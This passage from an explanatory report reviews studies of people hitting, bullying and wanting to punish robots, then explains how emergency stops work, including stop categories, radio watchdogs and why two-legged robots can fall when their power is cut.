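| Hammer blows | 9.64 (9.61) | 3.36 (3.63) |
| Pieces afterwards | 6.91 (4.55) | 4.86 (1.79) |

Students hit the less intelligent robot almost three times as often, but this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the difference in the number of pieces was not significant.

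The number of blows is also an awkward measure of reluctance, because a student who tapped the robot timidly would need more blows than one who swung hard. In the videos, Bartneck and colleagues saw some students start gently and hit harder each time, while others struck once with force, perhaps as a mercy killing. So a low count might mean that a student was unwilling to hurt the robot, or that they wanted to get it over with. The delay before the first blow would have been more informative, but the researchers couldn't measure it because a camera fault lost the sound from most of the recordings.

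Many students seemed to feel bad about what they were doing. One said "The robot is innocent", and another objected that the task was inhumane. Almost all the students giggled or laughed while hitting the robot, as some of Milgram's participants had done while giving shocks. The researchers thought the laughter relieved the pressure of an order the students didn't want to follow.

### Obedience and cheap robots

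Bartneck, one of the researchers behind both experiments, later accepted with Keijsers that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse (*The morality of abusing a robot*, 2020). The robots were also so simple and cheap that people might treat an advanced humanoid differently.

Obedience probably explains why the students hit the robot at all, but it doesn't easily explain why they hit one version more often, since both groups received the same order. The robot's price doesn't easily explain the difference either. Both groups had the same model, so a student could have thought the light-following one more expensive only because of how it behaved.

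The 2007 paper considers this possibility and grants that anyone would be slower to smash a Fabergé egg than a Nestlé chocolate egg. But it argues that a person told to kill a horse thinks about taking a life before the cost, and that a robot may seem expensive because it seems alive. This is plausible, but the researchers hadn't asked students how alive or how expensive the robot seemed. They also expected more sophisticated robots to produce stronger effects, just as people mind killing a horse more than killing a mouse. Few laboratories could afford to test this, because one android the paper mentions cost €200,000.

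An easier way to deal with the obedience problem is to give people an acceptable alternative. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in which people could either shake a robot violently or do a boring task. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task. In contrast, participants gave the Lego robot every shock despite its pleas. People may hurt a protesting robot when an experimenter insists, but avoid hurting one when the alternative is only a little boredom. Shaking a robot is much milder than destroying it, though, so this doesn't show how many people would refuse to use the hammer if they felt free to.

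### Attacks that nobody asked for

The best evidence on spontaneous attacks comes from studies of children. In *Why do children abuse robots?*, Kanda, Nomura and colleagues (2016) report that some children in a shopping mall insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. In 2020, members of the same group proposed a model of how this behaviour escalates, which they later tested on many more children.

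Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, built a model of how robot abuse escalates by observing nine children who had seriously abused a robot. A child approaches the robot, tries some mild abuse, moves on to physical abuse and finally attacks it severely. Other children seem to influence every stage. In 12 hours of data covering 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were there, and more likely to abuse it, mildly or physically, if another child was doing the same. Among 363 children who had physically abused the robot, studied over 40 hours, those whose companions joined in or encouraged them were more likely to escalate their abuse.

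These are correlations, and a group of rowdy friends might all have kicked the robot anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that adults should step in when the first child starts. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) argues that abuse is very difficult to stop once many children have joined in, and proposes that the robot should show anger at the first offence. That might work on a child who is testing the robot's limits, but it could frighten a passer-by who hasn't seen what provoked the robot.

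Robot bullying matters for safety even if the robot feels nothing. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that it can create hazards for the abuser and bystanders. A child kicking a humanoid is within reach of its arms and legs, so a staff member who stops the robot may be protecting the child as well as the machine.

Adults attack robots too. The best-known victim is hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot about three feet tall with pool noodles for arms. It had already travelled thousands of miles by relying on strangers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. In 2015 it set out across the United States, but after two weeks and about 300 miles, someone severed its head, tore off its arms and left it in a Philadelphia street.

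The attackers' motive is unknown. Yamada and colleagues cite a CBC report about doubts over surveillance footage that supposedly showed the attack. The case shows that a harmless and popular robot can meet someone who wants to destroy it, but not how common such people are. Before the attack, drivers had picked the robot up safely.

Other attackers may have had clearer grievances. Popular Science reports that people in San Francisco knocked over a security robot and smeared it with feces after an animal shelter used it to monitor homeless people. Vandals have also slashed the tyres of driverless cars and burned one. The article suggests that such machines can remind people of lost jobs, and quotes the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who thinks people may reject robots as outsiders. Someone who fears for their job or privacy feels threatened, but they aren't about to be struck and have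 time to complain to the robot's owner.

### How onlookers judge the attacker

Anyone who hits a robot in public will probably have an audience. Bartneck and Keijsers used unusually well-matched videos to test how people judge abuse of a robot and of a man. A film company had filmed several men bullying an actor, then used computer graphics to turn him into Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The 127 people in the analysis saw either the man or the robot in 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, and rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required).

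| What the clips showed | Average rating, human victim | Average rating, robot victim |
|---|---|---|
| People abusing the victim | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| The victim fighting back | 3.74 | 2.99 |

People judged the abuse of the robot about as harshly as the abuse of the man (p = 0.275). The researchers left out 39 people, most of whom found the clips unrealistic. With them included, abusing the robot looked slightly more acceptable than abusing the man, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.076).

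People may condemn cruelty they see on a screen but carry it out themselves if a researcher tells them to and gives a scientific reason. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the shock experiment, in which people gave a robot shocks that most of Milgram's participants wouldn't give a man in the same room.

The last two clips showed the victim throwing away a bully's hockey stick and then hitting and kicking the bullies. People found this less acceptable from the robot than from the man (p = 0.003), apparently because the same blows seemed more abusive coming from a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think a robot deserves protection but has no right to defend itself, and many people think of animals the same way. A robot that fights back may also be more frightening.

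The robot's body affects these judgements too. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and pushed a two-footed robot or a humanoid. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* reports further measurements from what is almost certainly the same experiment, because the number, ages and sexes of the participants match exactly.

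| Average | Spider-like | Two-footed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger people reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt people reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions on camera | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People were clearly angrier about the two-footed robot and the humanoid than about the spider. Guilt was clearly higher only for the two-footed robot, which people also found the eeriest. It also drew the most angry faces, but the averages are so low that a few expressive people probably made most of them.

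The experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of what people did to it. Tearing off legs is more destructive than pushing, so viewers might have been even angrier at the spider's attacker if the spider had looked less mechanical. But some viewers assumed that the person was testing how well the spider could walk with fewer legs, and nobody could mistake laughing at a robot and kicking it for a neutral test.

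In their written answers, people who had seen the spider mostly treated it as property. Those who had seen the other robots often judged the attackers' character, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Yang and colleagues also compared people who put more weight on care and fairness with people who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and found no clear difference in anger. Even in the latter group, about 40% of those who had seen the two-footed robot or the humanoid supported some legal protection for robots.

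### Hitting a robot out of fear

None of this shows how likely a frightened person is to hit a robot. The crawling robot posed no danger to the students, and hitchBOT couldn't go anywhere without strangers' help. People might lose their reluctance to hurt a robot that seems alive once they believe it could hurt them.

There is some evidence that a sense of threat changes how people treat a robot that seems to have a mind. In an experiment that Bartneck and Keijsers cite, people cut a robot's energy supply each time it gave a wrong answer. Those who saw more of a mind in the robot punished it more if they had been reminded that robots might be a threat, and less if they had not. But the researchers asked about the robot's mind only afterwards, so punishing the robot may have influenced how much of a mind people said it had. A general reminder is also a much weaker threat than a metal arm swinging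 at someone's head.

Swiderska and Küster, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people saw harmful robots as having less of a mind, which could make people more willing to hit them. Together with the punishment experiment, this gives no simple rule about whether a frightened person is less likely to attack a humanlike robot than a mechanical one.

The robots in the onlooker studies had done nothing to deserve abuse, so these studies don't show that people would condemn someone for hitting a robot in self-defence. People disliked seeing a robot use violence even after 14 scenes of provocation, so they may well sympathise with someone it attacks. But an onlooker may miss the robot's attack and see only a person beating a humanoid, much like in the videos that angered Yang's participants. They might then restrain the person instead of stopping the robot.

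Hitting a robot is also a poor way to stop it. Students with a hammer needed about six blows on average to destroy a toy robot that wasn't resisting, although the researchers had glued its batteries in place to make it last longer. A customer with a chair would probably do worse against a 35 kg humanoid, and would have to stay within its reach to keep hitting it. If there is no exit or stop button nearby, a shove that opens a way out may be reasonable. Once the robot has stopped moving, further blows protect nobody, and the person may be hitting it out of anger or a wish to punish it.

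## What do people want done with a robot that has hurt someone?

Once a robot has stopped, someone has to decide what happens to it. The restaurant in Cupertino put its dancing robot back to work with slower movements. Other owners might repair a broken part, change the program, take the robot out of use or destroy it. Any of these becomes a punishment if people do it because the robot did wrong, and not just to make it safer. People might erase a robot's memory, for example, to remove a fault or to punish it. Researchers have mostly asked about punishment in general, so we know less about what people want done to the machine itself.

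### How much people want to punish a machine

The largest of these studies, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war. The wrongdoer was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or completely autonomous.

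| Average rating, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very) | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible the wrongdoer was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much it deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines, but much less than they wanted to punish humans for the same acts. They also disagreed widely about how much to punish machines. The standard deviation of their answers was 1.28, whereas it would have been 1.12 if they had been spread evenly over the four possible answers. Many participants must therefore have wanted no punishment, while many others wanted the maximum.

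Robots and AI programs got almost the same ratings. But participants didn't see what the robot looked like, and someone who has just watched a humanoid kick a child might feel differently.

Participants also rated the people and companies behind the machine, such as its manufacturer and supervisor, and thought all of them deserved some punishment. Wanting to punish the machine therefore didn't mean excusing everyone else. But participants could give each party as much punishment as they liked, so the survey can't show whether they would punish a manufacturer less after seeing its robot punished.

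### The punishment gap

Before reading about the harmful act, participants who would judge a machine said whether punishing one would achieve anything and whether machines should have the things a court could take away. A fine works only if the offender owns something, and prison only if the offender has some freedom to lose.

| Question about AI programs and robots | Average answer (below zero means no) |
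|---|---|
| Would punishment reform the machine? | 0.55 |
| Would it deter the machine from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Would it achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Should machines have some physical independence? | −0.55 |
| Should machines own assets? | −0.96 |

Lima, Cha and colleagues had named this contradiction the "punishment gap" a year earlier in *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?* (2020), which reported early results from the same survey. The public wants to punish machines but believes that they cannot meaningfully be punished. The order of the questions makes the gap more striking, because many participants asked for punishment just after saying that it would neither deter a machine nor achieve retribution.

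Some of the gap comes from different people giving different answers. Participants who thought punishment would deter a machine wanted more of it (r = 0.34), as did those who thought it would achieve retribution (r = 0.28). But these correlations are modest, and belief in deterrence accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much people wanted to punish.

Reform was the only purpose that people thought punishing a machine could serve. But their views on reform had no correlation with how much they wanted to punish (r = −0.02), which counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that reform may be the main reason people want to punish machines. People seem to treat fixing a machine and punishing it as separate matters. If so, a restaurant that announces a software update may reassure customers about future safety without satisfying those who are angry that someone was hurt.

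The philosopher John Danaher had already described a narrower "retribution gap" in 2016, in which people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer but a robot isn't a suitable one. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a military version, in which a machine causes harm and neither its programmers, its commanders nor the machine itself is morally responsible. Critics reply that people can learn to control their urge for retribution, or that the gap is dangerous only if it destabilises the law. The survey shows that many people have this urge, but it doesn't show that leaving it unsatisfied causes harm.

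The urge to punish a robot may also be weaker face to face. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid confess to letting a runaway trolley kill four people when it could have flipped a switch and killed one instead. In two online studies, people were somewhat willing to punish the robot, apparently because they thought it had little capacity for emotion. People who met the robot in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it. The story was invented and the robot had done nothing to the participants, so a real victim might be much less forgiving.

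### Punishing a robot to teach it

If people think a robot can learn from punishment, they might accept punishment as a kind of repair. Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, tested this with an insect-like robot that had six breakable legs. They told participants that the robot was learning to walk along a marked path, although it actually walked at random and learned nothing. Participants were told to punish it whenever it strayed, by scolding it the first two times, shining a flashlight at its light sensor the next two, and breaking one of its legs each time after that. The robot trembled when people shone the light or broke a leg.

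The experimenter urged participants to continue if they hesitated, and ended the session after the third hesitation in a round. One person hesitated three times before even scolding the robot and took no further part. The other 20 were mostly students, with an average age of about 26. The table combines data from 19 usable videos and all 20 interviews.

| | Scolding | Flashlight | Breaking a leg |
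|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at this stage | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Hesitated before acting, first time | 32% | 0% | 47% |
| Laughed, first time | 68% | 11% | 37% |
| Thought it improved the robot's walking | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Sixteen of the 19 broke at least one leg, but, like the students with the hammer, they were following instructions, so their comments are better evidence of what they wanted. Eleven were reluctant to break the legs because they didn't want to destroy the robot, and 12 felt sorry for it at some point. Eleven thought other ways of teaching it would work better. Even those who broke several legs tended to take them equally from both sides, which kept the robot balanced.

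People preferred the flashlight, partly because it did no lasting damage and partly because it didn't resemble anything they would do to a person. So when the aim is to correct a robot, people seem to want it to keep working. But this robot's only offence was stepping over a line, so the experiment can't show what people would want done with a robot that had broken someone's arm.

### Revenge and the victim

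Punishing a machine may also be less satisfying than people expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) found that people punished machines for wrongdoing but felt less sense of justice afterwards than people who punished humans. Two follow-up studies replicated only some of these findings, so the difference may depend on the situation. Eng and Yam tested two possible explanations: punishment normally sends the offender a message, and it normally makes the offender suffer. A robot arm can't understand the message, and there is no reason to think it suffers.

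Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, is more hopeful about what punishing a machine can do for a victim. She imagines a driver who injures a pedestrian and never thinks about it again. A charity pays all the pedestrian's costs at once, so the pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel wronged. Mulligan calls what is missing "satisfaction", by which she means restoring the victim's standing in relation to whoever hurt them. An apology, a public judgement or revenge can provide it.

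Mulligan then argues that the robot can be the right target. Suppose a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers can't explain it. Mulligan thinks the robot caused the damage in the same sense that a dog causes a bite. The law can still make the manufacturer pay, but victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from someone they don't see as the cause. Since the purpose is to help the victim, her argument doesn't depend on whether the robot is morally to blame.

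Mulligan suggests that a court could take a harmful robot from its owner, much as it can order a vicious dog to be killed. The court might even give the robot to the victim, who could keep it or smash it with a baseball bat. Early medieval law did something similar with animals and objects that had caused death or serious damage. If losing the robot would be too hard on the owner, the court could instead order someone to examine the robot's code or erase its memory.

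There is little evidence that taking revenge on a robot would help victims. One experiment that Mulligan cites found that revenge was satisfying when the offender understood why they were suffering, and a robot may be unable to understand this in a way that people would appreciate. She hopes that an official ceremony could provide the missing recognition. She also cites research by Carlsmith and colleagues, who found that punishing someone can keep people thinking about the offence. Any relief a victim gets from attacking a robot might therefore be brief.

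### Who escapes blame

The main objection to punishing robots is that it could draw attention away from the people who made and operated them. A company could publicly destroy one robot and present the matter as closed. Lima and colleagues share this concern about robots as "human liability shields", and say that any punishment of a machine should add to human liability, not replace it.

Companies already have a reason to try something like this with software. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) say in *Till I can get my satisfaction* that Air Canada, for example, tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost the case, and the ruling made it as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for the rest of its website.

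Mulligan's argument also works best for accidents nobody could have foreseen, and most of the accidents described earlier were not like that. In Cupertino, a person apparently started the wrong dance or moved the robot too close to a table. In Austin, someone forgot to switch a robot off. Smashing either robot would not correct those mistakes. Mulligan accepts that when the fault in the code is clear, or many similar devices make the same error, people may reasonably blame the developer or manufacturer.

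The hardest cases are those in which no human committed a crime. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider making the AI criminally liable in such cases. According to Ungless and colleagues, they conclude that the drawbacks would be too great, and propose naming a "responsible person" in advance who would face liability for the system's crimes. Courts would then have someone to hold to account, and that person would have a strong reason to look for faults before anyone is hurt. A victim may not find this satisfying, especially if the responsible person had never touched the robot.

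### Would people choose destruction over repair?

No study seems to have asked people directly whether to destroy or repair a robot that has hurt someone. The closest may be an experiment on driverless cars by Waytz and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues describe. After an accident, participants answered questions about whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". The researchers combined answers like these into a measure of blame. They didn't offer repair as an alternative, so someone who agreed that the car should be destroyed may have wanted revenge or may just have thought it was unsafe.

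Ungless and colleagues list several open questions, including whether the public would regard deleting a system or giving it different work as punishment, and when blaming a machine reduces the blame people put on its developers. What people say may also differ from what they do. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, participants gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had treated them unfairly would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

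An experiment could test whether people want a robot destroyed out of fear or revenge. Researchers could describe an injury and ask people whether they wanted the robot repaired, reprogrammed, withdrawn or destroyed. Half the participants would also learn that engineers had found the fault and fixed it. If most people no longer wanted the robot destroyed once it was safe, they had mainly wanted protection. If they still did, that would be better evidence of a wish to punish.

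### Keeping the robot as evidence

Taking a robot out of service protects people nearby as well as destroying it would, provided nobody switches it back on. It also preserves the evidence of what went wrong. Many robots record the commands they receive, their joint positions and their sensor readings. The hardware is evidence too, because a log may show that a sensor gave a false reading but not that its mounting was loose.

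| Possible cause | Evidence an investigator would want | Who else may be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone started the wrong program | The record of commands, and the remote or phone that sent them | People near any robot with the same confusing controls |
| A sensor was damaged or badly calibrated | The sensor itself and its readings | Perhaps nobody, unless the factory made the same mistake on other robots |
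| The software had a fault | The exact software version and the robot's logs | People near every robot running that version |

Keeping the robot intact matters because people often disagree about the cause, as they did after the kicks in Shaoxing. An engineer might be able to settle whether a badly calibrated sensor was to blame, but checking the sensor's original calibration might be impossible if an angry crowd had smashed the robot.

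Destroying a robot also doesn't fix faults it shares with others. If 2,000 robots run the same faulty program, destroying one leaves 1,999 still running it. A fault that one robot learned from its own experience, like the gardener's habit of breaking windows, may disappear with that robot. But the robot has to be examined before it is destroyed to find out which kind of fault it had.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. A technician who resets the robot or installs an update may overwrite the software that caused the accident. Erasing the robot's memory, which Mulligan offers as a milder remedy, may do the same. It would be better to copy the logs and software first. For a restaurant, this means leaving the robot switched off after an accident, keeping its remote control and any phone used to operate it, and asking the manufacturer not to update it remotely. Cutting the power may erase whatever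 the robot held in temporary memory, but nobody should delay an emergency stop to save data.

Mulligan notes that some accidents will be too small to justify a full investigation. A few spilled sauces probably wouldn't justify one. When someone has been seriously hurt and wants the robot destroyed, that can wait until investigators have finished examining it.

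## How does an emergency stop work, and why is it harder on a robot that balances?

On most industrial machines, pressing a red button triggers a circuit that cuts power to the motors, and the machine stays still until someone deliberately restarts it. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop this way without hurting anyone. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

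### From the button to a robot at rest

The usual emergency stop button is a red, mushroom-shaped knob on a yellow background. It latches, meaning it stays down until someone twists or pulls it. A person can hit the button and jump back, and the robot will stay stopped.

Pressing the button normally opens an electrical circuit that has to stay closed for the motors to run, so a broken wire or loose plug also stops the robot. If the button had to send a signal instead, a button with a broken wire would look normal but do nothing. Safety circuits often have two separate paths, so that a single stuck contact can't keep the motors running.

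The circuit should also work without the software that controls the robot's ordinary movements, because that software may be at fault. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50 kg tracked rescue robot with an arm that reaches 1.54 metres. A small computer switches the power to the motors, but the wire that keeps the power on also runs through buttons on the arm, so pressing one cuts the power even if the computer has crashed.

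A stop button on a screen lacks this independence. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery*, a manual page for the company's four-legged RBQ robot, describes a physical button on the robot's rear and an on-screen button in its control program. Both have the same effect, but the on-screen button works only if the program and its connection to the robot are working. The phone app that staff used in Cupertino probably had the same weakness.

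Cutting the power stops the motors from driving a robot but doesn't remove its momentum. A heavy arm can keep swinging until friction or a brake stops it, and gravity can pull it down. Industrial arms therefore usually have brakes that springs push shut and electricity holds open, so a power cut applies them.

Releasing the button should not restart the robot, because someone may still be within its reach. RBQ's manual tells users to check that people and animals are at least 2 metres away before turning the button clockwise to release it. Users then put the robot back into its starting pose by hand if it has moved, and start it again with a separate command. Until then, the robot ignores any command to move.

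### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in when the motors lose power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on a robot arm | Effect on a standing two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The brakes close, perhaps with a jolt | It may collapse or topple |
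| 1 | Stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | It slows down smoothly before the brakes close | It can steady itself or crouch first |
| 2 | Stays on after the robot has stopped | It holds its position | It keeps standing |

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so whatever caused the dangerous movement could cause another.

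Category 0 isn't always the fastest way to stop. A car coasts for some distance after the driver switches off the engine, and would stop sooner if the driver braked. Similarly, a robot's motors can push against its movement while they have power.

A category 1 stop needs the motors and their controls to work for a little longer, so a fault in the controls that made the robot swing its arm could also spoil the stop. Engineers can limit this risk with an independent timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, even if the robot is still moving. If the braking failed completely, an arm moving at 1 m/s could then travel up to 50 cm before losing power.

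### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A robot needs other kinds of stop besides the emergency stop. ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and *The new standards for industrial robots* explains how its 2025 edition treats these other stops. The IBF Solutions article is by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the international robotics standards committee.

| Stop | What triggers it | What it should do | Default performance level |
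|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person who sees danger | End all the machine's dangerous functions | c |
| Protective stop | A safety device, such as a sensor that detects a person | End the dangerous functions that the device guards against | d |
| Normal stop | An operator, for example at the end of a shift | Stop safely, without dropping a load | Not listed in the article |

The performance level measures how reliable a safety function is, from a (lowest) to e (highest). A related standard, ISO 13849-1, defines the levels by how often a dangerous failure may occur. The limit is three failures per million hours at level c and one per million hours at level d. For a robot that runs day and night, that is about one failure in 38 years at level c and one in 114 years at level d.

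The emergency stop has the lower requirement, probably because it's a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. A protective stop may be the only thing protecting a person who hasn't noticed the danger.

The normal stop exists partly to keep people from misusing the emergency stop. If restaurant staff had to hit the emergency stop after every dance, they would soon no longer treat it as a sign of danger. They might also cause unnecessary damage, because an emergency stop can make a robot drop what it is holding.

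ISO 10218 also still sets the maximum "reduced" speed at 250 mm/s, the same 25 cm/s limit that Helander and colleagues called arbitrary.

### Stopping a robot by radio

Mobile robots often have wireless stops because a robot moving around a public square can't stay wired to a button. But a radio message may not arrive. If the robot stops only when it receives a stop message, anything that blocks the signal also disables the button.

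Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with two robotic trash barrels, which they describe in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*. Hidden researchers drove the barrels with gamepads in two New York plazas for a total of 20 hours in the summers of 2022 and 2023. A barrel moved only while its driver held down a button, so it would stop if the driver let go of the button or dropped the gamepad. If the remote in Shaoxing had worked this way, the robot would probably have stopped when it kicked the remote out of the engineer's hand.

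But the robot still has to detect that the driver has let go. In early tests, one robot went out of range just before the stop command reached it. Its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received, and the drivers could not stop it. Bu and colleagues solved this with a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that shuts off the motors if no new command arrives for one second. The gamepad system therefore has to keep sending commands even when the robot is standing still, or the watchdog will shut off the motors.

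A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 1.5 metres in the one second before the watchdog acted, and it would then still have to brake. That delay may be acceptable for a robotic trash barrel in an open square but not for a humanoid beside a restaurant table.

Athena's remote uses a shorter limit. It has a latching button and sends the robot a message indicating whether the motors may run, about 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over a slower long-range link. If no message arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts the power to its motors, so a flat battery in the remote would also stop it.

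The time limit is a compromise between false stops and missed stops. On the short-range links, messages arrive every 50 milliseconds, so the robot stops only after about six in a row are lost. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, a single lost message could stop the robot, and its operators would soon be tempted to switch off the feature. With a limit of three seconds, a robot at Athena's top speed of 1.5 m/s could travel 4.5 metres without anyone in control.

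Fabian and colleagues switched the remote's state 1,000 times in each of five settings. The last column of the table shows how far Athena would travel at top speed during the longest delay.

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 4 cm |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 17 cm |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 9 cm |
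| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 19 cm |
| Clear view, 12 m, long-range link only | 249 ms | 268 ms | 40 cm |

The short-range links usually added very little to a person's reaction time. The long-range link alone added about a quarter of a second, which could double the delay for someone with a finger already on the button.

The researchers got these times by releasing the stop and measuring how long the power took to come back on, because electricity left in the measuring circuit would have distorted a measurement of the power going off. They reasonably argue that the radio takes equally long to send either message, but the test leaves out the time Athena needs to come to rest. A thousand switchings are also too few to show that a stop is extremely reliable. A remote that failed an average of three times in every 1,000 presses would still have about a 5% chance of completing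 1,000 presses without a failure.

The parts for the remote and its receiver cost less than €90, so price is not a good reason to leave such a system off a robot that costs thousands. However, this is a research design, and a commercial product would also need the testing and paperwork that safety standards require.

### Why losing power can make a robot fall

Treating a lost signal as a command to stop works well for Athena and the trash barrels because they stay upright without power, but it made Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, fall. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller, but because the controller was outside the robot, communication problems caused falls.

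People stay standing by constantly making small corrections with their ankles and hips, and a two-legged robot does the same with its motors. ISO, the international standards body, describes these robots as having "actively controlled stability" in its draft safety standard. The definition also covers four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

A simple calculation shows how much a fall matters. Suppose that a humanoid of the average size in Prather and Keller's survey, 163 cm and 66 kg, tips over like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly along its length (L). The top of the pole hits the floor at a speed of

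v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². This gives about 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h. If the pole starts 5 degrees off vertical, it takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor.

The fall releases about 530 joules, which is the robot's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. The same robot walking at 0.4 m/s, the speed used in CALM, has only about 5 joules of energy from its forward motion. Cutting the power to a slow-walking humanoid could therefore turn a gentle bump into an impact with about 100 times the energy.

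Unlike a pole, a real robot would probably buckle at the knees when its motors lost power and land closer to its feet. The pole is nearer to the worst case, in which the joints stay stiff and somebody is standing where the robot lands.

The robot may also drop what it is carrying. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, the impact of a fall could damage the robot's lithium battery and start a fire.

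Agility responded by moving the safety controller onto the robot and giving Digit a category 1 stop. The controller is a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Losing the connection now triggers the same controlled stop. Agility still keeps its deployed Digits behind physical barriers, so it evidently doesn't think the stop is enough protection on its own.

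The extra movement of a controlled stop could hurt someone already in contact with the robot, as with the robotic arm that folded itself up. But cutting the power could drop the robot's full weight on them. Neither stop category is always safer, so designers need to test the stop with a dummy in several positions, including underneath the robot's arms.

The right kind of stop also depends on the robot's posture. The humanoid that thrashed on the floor in Beijing had already fallen, so cutting its power immediately would have added little danger. A safety controller could in principle cut the power at once when a robot is lying down and use a controlled stop when it is standing. This would require reliable posture sensing, since a faulty tilt sensor could trigger the wrong stop.

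### How particular robots stop

Manufacturers have dealt with the danger of falling in different ways. The table compares five designs, and most of its information comes from the companies themselves.

| Robot | How it stands | How it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | On a wheeled base | A button under a soft cover stops it immediately | A stranger may not know that the button is there |
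| RBQ | On four legs | A rear button makes its joints resist movement | It may sink onto whatever is beneath it |
| 4NE1 | On two legs | After a fault, it tries to recover its balance, then collapses onto itself | A person very close to it could still be hit |
| Digit, current version | On two legs | A button starts a controlled stop, then cuts the power | The stop needs working motors and controls |
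| Digit 5 | On two legs | It moves away, halts or kneels when it detects a person | The sensors have to detect the person |

Pepper is the simplest case because it doesn't stand on legs. Aldebaran's support page, *PEPPER*, says people can press the emergency stop button through the cover, and recommends doing so after a liquid spill, a fall or unexpected movement. The button stays down once pressed, so staff can use it to prevent accidental starts while they clean or store the robot. The emergency stop doesn't save the robot's data, which could hinder an accident investigation.

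RBQ's rear button puts all the joints into "High Damping" mode, in which they ignore commands and resist movement without locking in place. Like a door closer that stops a door from slamming, a damped joint resists harder the faster it is pushed. The robot's body should therefore sink slowly under its own weight instead of dropping as it would if the joints went limp.

The damping could make it harder to free a hand caught in one of RBQ's legs. The manual warns against forcing the joints in this mode, so a helper who follows this warning would have to release the emergency stop before moving the leg. Rescuers need to know in advance how to free a person from a robot, and the safest method may differ between models.

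Neura's 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Falling straight down is better than toppling onto someone two metres away. But Reger was describing how the robot responds when it detects a fault, and it may respond differently when someone presses stop. His claim would also be more convincing with published tests of how far the robot's head and arms travel as it collapses.

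Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The robot isn't afraid. Kneeling reduces the height of its centre of mass, and halving that height halves the energy a fall can release. This is useful for a robot that weighs 129 kg, almost twice the average weight in Prather and Keller's survey.

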